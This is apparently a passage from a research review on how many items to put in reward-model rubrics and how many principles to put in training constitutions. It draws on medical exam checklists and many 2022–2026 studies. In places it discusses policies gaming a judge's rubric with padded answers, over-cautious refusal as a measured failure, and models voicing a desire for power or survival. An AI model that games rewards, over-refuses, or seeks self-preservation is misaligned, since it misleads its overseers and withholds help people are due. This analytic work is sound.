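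This checklist asked for ratings from one to five on several aspects of each image, rather than yes-or-no answers. Images the physician had not made scored zero, and the maximum total was 440 points. When Nielsen and colleagues used average ratings instead of totals, agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.66. Dividing every total by the same number would not have changed agreement, so the averages presumably left out the missing images. If so, much of the 0.95 came from counting how many of the required images each physician had made. Counting works well here because national guidelines specify which images a complete examination contains.

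### What a high correlation can hide

Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared checklist scores with overall ratings at 20 exam stations taken by 93 Saudi medical students. One score explained between 35% and 87% of the variation in the other, depending on the station. The lowest figure came from a physical examination station where the average score was 98%, which left little variation to explain. The figure also varied widely among stations testing the same kind of skill, from 40% to 85% across the five on taking a patient's history.

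Khan and Khan recommend that when the checklist score and the global rating disagree, the decision to pass or fail should rest mainly on the checklist, with the global rating helping in borderline cases. Their data cannot support that recommendation, because a disagreement does not show which score is wrong.

In the Rwandan examination of 36 students, total checklist scores and total global ratings correlated at 0.92. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues report that no student failed a station by checklist score, while examiners recorded six failures in their global ratings, even though those ratings averaged 94% against 84% for the checklists. A likely reason is that marks for routine steps on the checklist outweighed an error that the examiner considered unacceptable. Six failures among 540 station results hardly affect the correlation, but they are the cases in which an unsafe student might pass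 if only the checklist were used.

### Which conditions favour each method

People often recommend checklists for inexperienced raters, who may not know what good performance looks like. Ilgen and colleagues thought checklists might reduce the need for training but said this needed further study. *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) found little support for the idea. Twelve raters watched videos of 12 veterinary students doing tasks such as haltering a cow and suturing skin. For the six raters with no OSCE experience, reliability was 0.42 with the checklist and 0.70 with the global scale. For the six experienced raters, it was 0.76 and 0.86. However, every rater completed the checklist first, which may have prepared them for the global rating.

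Schneider, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment*, avoided this problem by having two assessors at each station, one using a scale with detailed instructions for the task and the other using a scale with brief general prompts. Both scales covered the same five areas, and 23 of the 25 assessors were trained student tutors. Across 80 students, internal consistency was 0.70 for the detailed scale and 0.80 for the general one. Reaching the same reliability target would take 13 stations with the detailed scale and 10 with the general one. The assessors had practised on videos beforehand, and they probably shared a clear idea of good work because abdominal ultrasound is a narrow task. The result is therefore weak evidence about wholly untrained raters.

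A detailed list works better when a task has an accepted procedure and the learners are novices who still need to follow each step. A list also gives specific feedback, which Ilgen and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues both mention as a possible advantage in teaching. An overall judgement works better when there are several good ways to do a task, when performers are skilled enough to take shortcuts, or when quality depends on order and emphasis. For the letter to the landlord, a list can check the amount and the payment date, but judging whether the letter is persuasive requires considering it as a whole. When the essential points are known but there are different ways to reach them, the results of Yudkowsky and colleagues support using a short list of those points.

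### Where the comparison with training a model breaks down

Some of the medical figures measure consistency across stations, or whether a candidate who does well on one task also does well on others. That question does not arise in training, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Agreement between raters within a station is more relevant, and the review found almost no difference in this between checklists and global scales. The echocardiography study compared interns with consultants, whereas answers from a single policy are usually much closer in quality, so a method that separates beginners from experts may not separate those answers.

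Students are also graded with a checklist only a few times. The Rwandan students attempted each of their 15 stations once. In the medical training runs of Gunjal and colleagues, a single pass through the prompts would give the policy about 320,000 graded answers to learn from.

Students adapt to the scoring method when they know it in advance. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist scored higher on the checklist and lower on broad ratings than students who expected ratings. Those expecting a checklist asked many closed questions to gather information, while the others asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient. If expectation alone can change behaviour this much, repeated optimization could change it far more.

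An examination also limits thoroughness in a way that training may not. A student with six minutes at a station loses time on every unnecessary question, but a policy can write a longer answer unless the reward or a length limit discourages it. The policy could then meet all 20 items in the invented checklist, including the 14 unrelated to the diagnosis, and earn full marks for an answer that makes the useful advice hard to find.

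An overall rating might also lose its advantages under this pressure. A policy trained on one judge's overall scores gets thousands of attempts to discover what impresses that judge, far more than a student gets with an examiner.

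## Choosing how many rubric items to write

Researchers have tried rubrics with as few as two or three items per prompt and as many as about fifty, and the longer ones did better in some cases and worse in others. Only one of these experiments varied the number of items alone, and it removed just a few per rubric. In experiments that also compared better-written items with worse ones, the quality of the items usually mattered more than the number.

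### Training on shorter and longer rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on full medical rubrics and another on only the items labelled essential. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, the first policy scored 37.2% and the second scored 34.9%. The medical rubrics they released average 7.5 items, of which 31% are essential. If the rubrics in this comparison had a similar mix, about five extra items per prompt raised the score by 2.3 points.

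Some of that gain may be chance. Elsewhere the paper reports 35.9%, 1.3 points lower, for a policy trained on what appear to be the same full rubrics. Removing the labels that mark items as essential, important or optional raised the score to 38.8%, so telling the judge which items mattered most did not help. Giving the rubric writer a reference answer made a larger difference than adding items. When OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the rubrics without one, the policy scored 32.4% instead of 35.9%.

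Shen and colleagues' method splits any item that many sample answers meet, which lengthens rubrics much more. It filters out new items that overlap with existing ones or favour answers from a weaker model. On a judging benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 items to about 20 in three rounds. Grading eight answers per prompt would then take about 160 verdicts instead of about 59.

Shen and colleagues used the same method to write rubrics for 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and trained two small models on them. The table gives the trained models' scores in percent on BiGGen Bench and on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult clinical conversations.

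| Source of the reward | BiGGen, Qwen3-4B | BiGGen, Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Judge's overall verdict | 78.5 | 66.3 | 57.0 | 44.1 |
| Rubric written in one pass | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| Split and filtered, weights corrected for overlap | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

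With equal weights, splitting and filtering rubric items added about two points on BiGGen Bench but less than one on the clinical conversations in HealthBench-Hard. There, correcting the weights for overlap between items added more than the extra items had.

The proxy score makes splitting rubrics look much more effective than the held-out scores do. For Qwen3-4B, the proxy score rose by about 150% to 160% during training on the split rubrics with corrected weights, compared with 10% to 20% on the one-pass rubrics, but the held-out scores on BiGGen Bench differed by only 3.6 points. Splitting produces items that few answers meet at first, so the proxy score probably started lower and had more room to grow in percentage terms.

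In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried the longest rubrics. Their method has a model search for evidence about each prompt before writing the rubric, and every item counts equally. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with four sizes of rubric. Of their six tests, three require the model to search for information and three are multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge and reasoning.

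| Items requested per rubric | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | LocalSearch Bench | Average, search | Average, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 36.3 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

As rubrics get broader, the average search score falls by 3.3 points before it rises, although Mei and colleagues write that search scores improve monotonically. The fall is mostly due to an eight-point drop on ResearchQA. Such a sharp dip in the middle of the range more likely reflects something about that run or its rubrics than a real penalty for 15 to 25 items. On the reasoning tests, the model trained with the shortest rubrics gained four points over the starting model, while the others gained about one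 point or less.

Each rubric size had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the pattern. The test scores are noisy too. When Mei and colleagues tested another of their models on 100, 400 and 800 questions per benchmark, its multiple-choice scores varied by three to five points. With 400 questions per test, the reasoning average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gap between the shortest and longest rubrics is 3.8 points, about twice the standard error of a difference between two such averages, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

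The sizes in the table are also the number of items requested, not the number the rubrics contained. The scores for 5–8 items exactly match those of the paper's standard model, whose rubrics averaged 10.5 items.

### Judging with shorter and longer rubrics

Another test uses less compute because it skips the training. It measures how often a judge with a rubric picks the better of two existing answers. Shen and colleagues used two collections of answer pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. PPE has about 10,200 pairs judged by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The table gives accuracy in percent for two judges.

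| Rubric given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights corrected for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

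Both judges did worse with rubrics written from the prompt alone than with no rubric, and on JudgeBench they did worse than chance. Ties may explain part of this, because two answers that both meet a set of generic items get the same total, and under the paper's rule neither wins.

Most of the recovery came from improving the items rather than adding more. Showing the rubric writer some sample answers raised accuracy by 9 to 24 points. Splitting and filtering the items, which nearly tripled their number, added another 2 to 7 points. The choice of sample answers still mattered after splitting. The best results used answers from two strong models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Shen and colleagues replaced Gemini's answers with a small Llama model's, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 60.3%.

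Searching longer for new items stopped improving accuracy. The method ends its search after a set number of rejected proposals. With limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rejections, accuracy was 68.6%, 67.4%, 70.0% and 66.3% with equal weights, and 71.4%, 72.0%, 73.3% and 73.1% with weights corrected for overlap. A score on 350 pairs has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so these figures cannot identify the best limit. They do suggest that with the correction, a longer search neither hurt nor helped. This would follow from the error bound if the late items mostly repeated earlier ones.

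*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found continuing gains on a different task, predicting which of two generated images people prefer. For each pair of images in a small labelled set, a model drafts several rubrics that explain people's choice. A model then checks whether each draft leads to the same choice, and a final call merges those that do into one rubric for all prompts. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the preferred image 67.2% of the time without a rubric.

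| Drafts per labelled pair | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Gain per added draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | – | – |
| 5 | 70.2% | 0.4 points | 0.10 points |
| 10 | 72.1% | 1.9 points | 0.38 points |
| 20 | 74.4% | 2.3 points | 0.23 points |

The paper describes finer decomposition as increasingly important at higher numbers of drafts, but the gain per draft was largest between five and ten. More drafts don't necessarily mean more items in the final rubric. The method needs as few as 100 labelled pairs, so twenty drafts per pair would mean merging up to 2,000 drafts, and the merged rubric need not be any longer. The experiment therefore supports writing more drafts and keeping the best material, which is different from making the judge check more items.

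Adding examples of human preferences and the reasons for them to the drafting instructions helped much more than writing extra drafts. With five drafts per pair, the examples raised accuracy from 70.2% to 85.0%. Going from five drafts to twenty without the examples added 4.2 points.

Removing rubric items can leave a reward model's accuracy almost unchanged. A reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one on a public collection in which most rubrics had at least seven items, then retrained it with a few items randomly hidden from each rubric. Accuracy was 95.65% with full rubrics and 95.70%, 95.23% and 95.37% in the three reduced versions. According to the paper's text, these versions hid one to three items, but the table labels them zero to two.

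Liu and colleagues conclude that many of the items were redundant. That is plausible, but the rubrics' original authors generated them with a model that had been shown which answer people preferred, so even a few remaining items might reveal the preference. Accuracy was also close to its ceiling, so a loss of 0.42 points meant about 10% more errors. Hiding five or six items would have been a more demanding test.

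### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as an item. Mei and colleagues compared GPT-5's rubrics, which averaged 24.4 items of 4.8 words, with rubrics from the first round of their own method, which averaged 10.5 items of 14.7 words. GPT-5's rubrics had more items but less text, roughly 117 words against 154. Many of their items were steps on a single scale, which give partial credit without covering anything new. In a rubric about artificial turf and lung damage, for example, an answer earned basic credit for giving one adult breathing rate and more for giving a range.

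Rubric items also need different properties for judging and for training. When a judge compares existing answers, an item is useful if the better answers meet it more often. In training, the policy changes its answers to meet the item, so meeting it has to improve them. Shen and colleagues found that their one-pass rubrics made judges less accurate than no rubric in three of four tests, yet led to slightly better policies than a judge's overall verdict did in all four training comparisons.

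Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested directly whether meeting generated items improves an answer. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the same model edit each answer, changing as little as possible, to meet every item in a rubric written by another model. They then scored the edited answers against the physicians' own items:

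$$Q = \frac{\text{physicians' items met after editing} - \text{physicians' items met before}}{\text{physicians' items not met before}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the edits fixed everything the physicians had found missing. The edits brought no improvement for rubrics by the small model Qwen3.8-27B, and a statistically significant but small improvement for rubrics by the much stronger Opus-5. But editing answers to fail the generated items substantially lowered their scores on the physicians' items. This difference did not show up in standard measures of similarity between generated and expert rubrics, on which all the generated rubrics had middling scores.

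A likely reason is that failing every item means removing basic content that any sensible rubric would require, while meeting the remaining items often means adding details that only one rubric asks for. Items that are irrelevant, or that restate in more detail a point the answer already covered, would produce this result. For a policy that already answers well, a longer generated rubric may therefore help detect when answers get worse without helping to improve them. However, editing an answer once is not the same as training, and a policy might find better ways to meet the same items.

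The right number of items also depends on what the final test rewards. ResearchQA measures how many of about 7.5 listed points an answer covers, so a policy benefits from learning to include more. On a question about childhood tuberculosis in Nigeria, Mei and colleagues' policy trained on GPT-5's rubrics searched for prevalence, clinical features and treatment outcomes together. The policy trained on the benchmarks' own rubrics searched only for prevalence, and its answer left out treatment outcomes. A multiple-choice question gives no credit for covering more points. A longer rubric also gives less weight to the correct conclusion: with equal weights, an item for it counts for an eighth of an eight-item rubric but only a fiftieth of a fifty-item one.

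A short rubric can still be broad, though. The benchmarks' own rubrics averaged 8.9 items, and training on them led to a search average of 51.0, slightly above the 50.6 from the longest rubrics in the size comparison. The benchmarks' rubrics had the advantage of closely resembling the test criteria, so they contained the right items.

Added items can also be bad. Shen and colleagues show the rubric for a request to write an email selling website speed improvements. The email was supposed to be as short as possible and focus on the money customers would gain. The first draft of the rubric has seven items, including a 100-word limit and a warning against technical details. The final version has 30 items and replaces the word limit with a vague item about concise language. New items reward statistics, case studies, a metaphor, the steps of the service and the specific technologies involved,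 which makes it hard for an email to meet every item and stay short. Two separate items reward mentioning search rankings.

The filter against items that favour weaker models may not catch this. If the stronger model tends to write fuller answers, an item that rewards extra detail will favour that model and so appear valid. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer brevity or caution, and they recommend switching it off or replacing it there. Their method also added items that reward imaginative storytelling to the rubric for a simple question about how many apples are left.

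### Testing number separately from quality

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of items by hiding some at random, but they hid only a few and did not train a policy. A fuller test would start with a pool of 40 items per prompt, all written with one method and screened with one filter, and draw random subsets of 5, 10 and 20 items from it. Random subsets have the same average quality as the pool, so differences between the sizes would come from the number of items. Each size would need several training runs with different draws, and all runs would use the same prompts, judge and number of steps. Judges who see no rubric could then compare the overall quality of the answers.

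A companion experiment would keep the number of items at ten and vary their quality, for example by comparing ten random items with the ten that best separate good answers from bad ones. Together, the two experiments would show whether a developer's time is better spent writing more items or improving the existing ones.

A larger subset of rubric items both covers more requirements and averages out more of the judge's errors. Researchers could separate these effects by training one policy on 20 different items and another on ten items that the judge checks twice, with different wording each time. Both rewards would use 20 verdicts, but the second would cover only ten requirements.

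The full design would take at least a dozen training runs, but a version without training takes little compute. A judge first gives a separate verdict on every item for a few hundred pairs of answers that people have compared. A program can then compute the accuracy of thousands of random subsets of items without calling the judge again. Plotting accuracy against the number of items would show where more items stop improving the choice between existing answers, though not how a policy would respond to them.

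### Writing, splitting and filtering items

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rubric should have the fewest criteria that separate better answers from worse ones, cover the requirements and leave room for stronger models to improve. Its method drafts five rubrics, keeps the best, adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. On HealthBench, a model trained on the resulting rubrics did 4.5% better than one trained on rubrics made with Shen and colleagues' method. That comparison tests the whole method, so it does not show how much each step contributes.

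Removing misleading items needs particular care. Tkachenko and colleagues take the share of stronger-model answers that meet an item and subtract the share of weaker-model answers that do. The difference estimates the item's edge, provided the stronger model's answers really are better. They base this estimate on five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker one, and delete items that fall below -0.10. If the answers are independent and the judge makes no errors, such a small sample often leads to the wrong decision.

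| Stronger answers that meet the item | Weaker answers that meet it | True edge | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 38% |
| 40% | 60% | -0.2 | 61% |

The test thus deletes about a fifth of these useful items and keeps about two-fifths of the harmful ones. Collecting three verdicts per answer reduces the judge's random errors but does not make up for having so few answers. A developer can use the test to decide which items to reread, or pool similar items from many prompts to get a better estimate.

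The evidence supports the following procedure, with the letter to the landlord as the example.

1. Collect about eight answers before writing anything, including some from the current policy and some from at least two strong models. Add a reference answer if one exists.
2. Draft several rubrics and merge their best items. Each item should contain one requirement that the judge can check without looking elsewhere. "Asks for the deposit back and states the amount" should become two items, with the original weight divided between them according to how much each part matters.
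3. Compare the draft with the request and add any explicit requirement that is missing. Then write a bad answer that meets every item. If a letter can state the amount and the payment date while threatening the landlord, the rubric needs an item that forbids threats.
4. Look for items that nearly all the sampled answers meet, and split them only where the parts matter separately. Keep an essential item even if every answer meets it now, because a policy that no longer gets credit for politeness may stop being polite.
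5. Remove overlap. Shen and colleagues' instructions treat a new item as redundant if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, so that using both would hardly change the scores. Items with different wording can still overlap, so check whether their verdicts agree on almost every sampled answer.
6. Read every item that weaker answers meet more often than stronger ones. Delete it if it rewards a fault, but keep it if the stronger model is simply too wordy or too confident.
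7. Edit a few good answers so that they meet the items they had failed, and ask someone who knows the subject whether the edits improved them. Delete the items whose edits made the answers longer but no more useful.
8. Repeat the additions and deletions once, since Tkachenko and colleagues found that a second round brought their rubrics closer to those of experts. Stop when new proposals mostly repeat existing items or no longer change which sampled answers rank highest, even if the list has only six items.

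## Choosing how many principles to put in a constitution

Constitutional AI, the method of Bai and colleagues, applies one principle at a time, whereas a judge using a rubric checks every item against every answer. A longer constitution therefore adds variety across training examples without adding checks on each one.

### What a longer constitution changes

In the first stage, Bai and colleagues had a model answer prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, then criticize and rewrite each answer four times, using a newly drawn random principle each time. They fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, they trained a reward model on a judge's comparisons of answers, each made using one random principle.

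With 16 principles, a given principle has a 23% chance of guiding at least one of a prompt's four rewrites. Across 182,831 such prompts, each principle still guided about 46,000 rewrites and 11,000 comparisons. With 160 principles, each would guide a tenth as many.

The reward model learns from the judge's probabilities, so it ends up close to their average. If principle *j* leads the judge to prefer answer A over answer B with probability *pⱼ*, the average over *N* principles is

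$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j$$

Suppose a judge compares two letters to a landlord. One is polite but cites a clause that the lease doesn't contain, and the other is blunt but accurate. Under sixteen principles about harm and manners, the judge picks the polite letter with an average probability of 0.6. Under a seventeenth principle, about accuracy, it always picks the blunt one. Adding that principle lowers the average only to 0.565, so the reward model still learns to score the inaccurate letter higher. To reverse the preference, the judge would have to use the accuracy principle in more than a sixth of such comparisons.

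A new principle that matters for only some prompts should be drawn more often for those prompts. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* when they trained a reward model to discourage five traits, such as a stated desire for power. They wrote four principles per trait and drew each one only for questions about its own trait, so each principle was used in a quarter of the comparisons it was written for. If they had drawn from all twenty principles every time, each would have been used in a twentieth of them.

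### Experiments on the number of principles

In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared constitutions of different sizes by having a reward model score the harmlessness of answers rewritten under each one. The number of principles had no significant effect on the scores. They expected more principles to make the answers more varied, which would give reinforcement learning more to explore. They did not measure this, although a figure caption in their paper presents the gain in variety as a finding.

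This was a weak test of whether more principles help. The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harmful content, which left little for further principles to improve. Many of the 16 principles were also similar. The scores were for rewritten answers, not for policies trained with constitutions of different sizes. Bai and colleagues noticed that the reward model behaved more robustly when they drew from 16 principles than when they used the same one for every comparison, but they give no figures.

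Later experiments instead measured how well a list of principles lets a judge predict people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reversed the usual procedure by starting with pairs of answers that people had already compared. A language model proposed principles that would explain the choices, and a judge received the best ones as a single list. In a test with artificial data based on three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, accuracy rose when the list grew from one principle to three and again from three to five, but improved little beyond that. A list slightly longer than the true number of rules probably helps because some of the proposed principles don't accurately capture a rule.

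We don't know how many rules underlie real preferences. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found only marginal gains after 20 to 30 principles on three collections of human preferences. On data from Chatbot Arena, accuracy declined with longer lists. Like the rubric experiments, these results show diminishing returns for judging existing answers, but they don't show how a policy would respond to training.

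### Selecting principles from a long list

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten constitutions without losing anything useful. They collected 495 statements about good behaviour from earlier constitutions, public consultations and psychological research, then dropped one constitution and most of the crowdsourced statements, which left 185. They used a language model to turn each statement into an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", and corrected about 12% of the results by hand.

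A small model, Llama-3-8B, then applied each of the 185 principles to 1,800 conversations in which people had chosen between two responses. On average, a principle matched people's choices 57.8% of the time, an edge of about 0.16. The best principle reached 62.5% and the worst 51.1%.

To shorten the list, Kyrychenko and colleagues borrowed methods that psychologists use to shorten questionnaires:

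1. They removed principles that largely duplicated others.
2. They built a network in which principles that tended to agree were closely linked, and found six clusters.
3. They repeated the analysis on 500 resampled versions of the data and kept the principles that stayed in the same cluster more than 90% of the time.
4. From these they kept the principles with at least moderately strong links to the rest of the network.

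Fourteen principles remained after selection, but no step required a principle to pick the better response. A principle that consistently picked the worse one could survive, while one that matters only in rare situations could be dropped because it has little in common with the others. The method is cheap because it needs no human judgements, but without them it cannot distinguish a good principle from a bad one.

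Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train a model on these 14 principles. Instead, they applied the procedure to Anthropic's 58 principles, kept 15, and fine-tuned one copy of a small model with all 58 and another with the 15, using 11,230 conversations for each.

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to get round safety training | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
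| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Handling requests for misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter constitution did clearly better on the first test and about as well on the others, possibly because each principle was used more often. If each conversation received one random principle, each of the 15 covered about 750 conversations, while each of the 58 covered about 190. The result suggests that most of the 58 principles were unnecessary, though there was only one training run per constitution. It doesn't suggest that the selection method found the right 15, because there was no comparison with 15 principles chosen at random.

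A second test raises doubts about whether the individual principles mattered at all. Another copy of Llama-3-8B compared the trained models' answers to 300 prompts with those of the original model, using each of the 58 principles in turn. On average, the model trained on 58 principles won 45.5% of these comparisons and the model trained on 15 won 45.9%, so both did slightly worse than the original model when judged by their own principles.

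Leaving a principle out also made little difference to how well the model followed it. The shorter constitution omitted a principle about caution with medical advice, yet the model trained on it won 63.3% of comparisons on that principle, against 62.0% for the model trained on the longer one. Both models did badly on a principle about ethical sensitivity, which was in both constitutions. The two models' win rates differed by at most 5.7 percentage points on any of the 20 principles with published results, which could be chance with 300 prompts. Training seems to have made both models generally more cautious without teaching them separate principles.

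Findeis and colleagues tested two steps of selection by leaving out one at a time. They kept duplicate principles in one version, and in another they picked principles at random instead of testing whether each one predicted people's choices. The table gives the judge's agreement with the original choices in percent, averaged over six runs.

| Data | Full method | Duplicates kept | No testing |
|---|---|---|---|
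| Artificial, neutral tastes | 86.7 | 80.0 | 51.7 |
| Artificial, ordinary values | 92.2 | 93.9 | 69.4 |
| Artificial, reversed values | 84.4 | 83.9 | 31.1 |
| Human choices, reversed | 66.4 | 70.0 | 40.8 |

Keeping duplicates hurt in one case, helped slightly in two and made almost no difference in the fourth, but all these changes were small compared with the variation between runs. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repetition can help when a principle goes against the judge's preferences, as it does in the reversed data. Skipping the tests lowered scores by 23 to 53 points, so a developer with limited time should check principles against human choices before looking for duplicates.

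That check needs separate data for the final evaluation. Clifford and colleagues chose up to 30 principles whose majority vote best predicted people's choices. The vote was right 69.5% of the time on the data used for the selection but only 60.7% on new data. They then repeated the selection after improving the candidates. They tried each one on up to 100 labelled pairs, dropped those that rarely applied or often failed, and had a model rewrite the borderline ones using examples of their successes and failures. With these principles, accuracy on new data rose to 64.6%, although the pool was half the size.

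### General and specific principles

A single broad principle might replace a long list if the judge can work out the details. Kundu and colleagues tested this with an instruction amounting to "do what's best for humanity". They compared the resulting reward model with the one trained on specific principles about the five traits, both with 175 billion parameters.

The specific principles were slightly better at discouraging the traits they named. The general instruction came close, and it worked better for identifying ordinary harmful content than a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues also used it to train a policy, which crowdworkers found almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with a longer list of principles about specific harms. The policy trained with the general instruction was much less likely to express a desire for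 power or survival, which the longer list did not target.

Kundu and colleagues also warn that a short constitution leaves important questions of value to a model whose reasoning people cannot inspect. If the result is wrong, there is no specific sentence to correct. Bai and colleagues had specific principles to correct when their policy became preachy and accusatory. They rewrote some of them to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

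Generally worded principles can also work well for judging answers. In Kyrychenko and colleagues' data, the two principles that best matched people's choices about helpfulness were to pick the better answer (68.5%) and to pick the more helpful one (66.8%). For harmlessness, the top principles were about human rights, respect and personal safety, and none matched more than 61.6% of people's choices.

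*Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study of mental-health chatbots, kept the number of principles at four and varied only how specific they were. It trained one copy of a one-billion-parameter model on four specific principles, another on four vague ones, and a third on two of each. One specific principle was to include relevant crisis resources, such as the American 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Its vague counterpart was to "ensure access to critical resources". Trained evaluators scored answers to 100 questions against five guidelines, for a maximum of 50 points.

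| Principles used in training | Total score | Consistent response in a crisis (of 10) | Crisis resources (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.74 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Four vague | 18.29 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| Two vague, two specific | 19.45 | 1.25 | 2.23 |
| Four specific | 24.08 | 2.69 | 2.91 |

Making the two principles about professional help and crisis resources vaguer cut the total by 4.63 points, from 24.08 to 19.45, even though the number of principles stayed the same. Making the other two vague as well lowered it by only another 1.16 points. Most of the benefit of specific wording therefore came from the first two principles. Writing a second vague principle about safety would probably not have replaced either of them.

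The scoring favoured the specific principles because the scoring guidelines, like those principles, rewarded giving crisis resources and encouraging people to seek help. The study compares one trained model per version and reports no measure of chance variation. Even the best model scored below 3 out of 10 on both crisis measures, so none of these constitutions made a model safe for someone in danger.

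A general instruction may have worked so well for Kundu and colleagues because their models were 175 times as large as the one in the mental-health study. They found that recognizing many of the traits required a large model. A small model may need to be told that a person in crisis needs a phone number, which a more capable model can infer from a general aim. A specific principle is also useful when the developer wants something that a sensible reader could not infer, such as a particular helpline.

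### When principles conflict

Every added principle can conflict with those already there. Fifteen principles form 105 pairs and 58 form 1,653, although most pairs never conflict in practice. When the judge uses one principle at a time, nobody sees the conflict. The judge decides one comparison on honesty and the next on kindness, and the reward model learns a compromise that nobody chose. In a review of earlier work, *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly notes that annotators and training algorithms have to settle such conflicts at their own discretion.

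Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched systematically for conflicts. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve costs. The researchers gave more than 300,000 such requests to 12 leading models and measured how far the answers differed.

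Five of the models came from OpenAI, which publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. Three judges checked those models' answers against it. All five models broke the rules in 0.7% of cases where their answers were similar and in 9.7% of cases where their answers differed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found direct contradictions. In some cases, helping broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so the 9.7% figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

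The judges also disagreed about what the rules meant. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one answer helped a parent plan a science course that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was correct, and another rejected it because the omissions made it inaccurate. Adding another principle in favour of accuracy would not settle this, because the dispute is about what accuracy requires.

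Clifford and colleagues found a similar gap when they kept the principles fixed and changed only the method of applying them. A judge that read the whole list agreed with a majority vote of the separate principles in 73.4% of cases. Their improved principles raised this to 78.4%. Better wording can reduce the room for interpretation, but a list still leaves open which principle should take priority when they conflict.

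*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) examined trade-offs between principles in medical ethics. It gave ten open models 400 clinical dilemmas, with and without a constitution in their instructions, but did not train them on the constitutions. The three constitutions were one from the American Medical Association (AMA), one from the World Health Organization (WHO), and a short prompt about avoiding harm. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2 on respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

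Yang, Huang and colleagues found no constitution that was best for every model. The WHO text gave the highest overall score for eight of the ten models, but it cut Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25 and made it worse on all four principles. With the AMA text, six models improved on all four principles, and so did the average across models, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that no constitution improves all four at once. Checking which constitution suits a model takes little work, since a trial with 30 dilemmas picked the same one as the full test 89% of the time.

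Once a developer finds a conflict between principles, a priority rule or a worked example is more useful than another general principle. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the problem to the work of judges, who clarify a rule by applying it to varied cases. A constitution could likewise include the rule that an assistant may soften bad news but not hide it, with a worked example in which a patient asks about a poor prognosis.

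### What developers did in 2026

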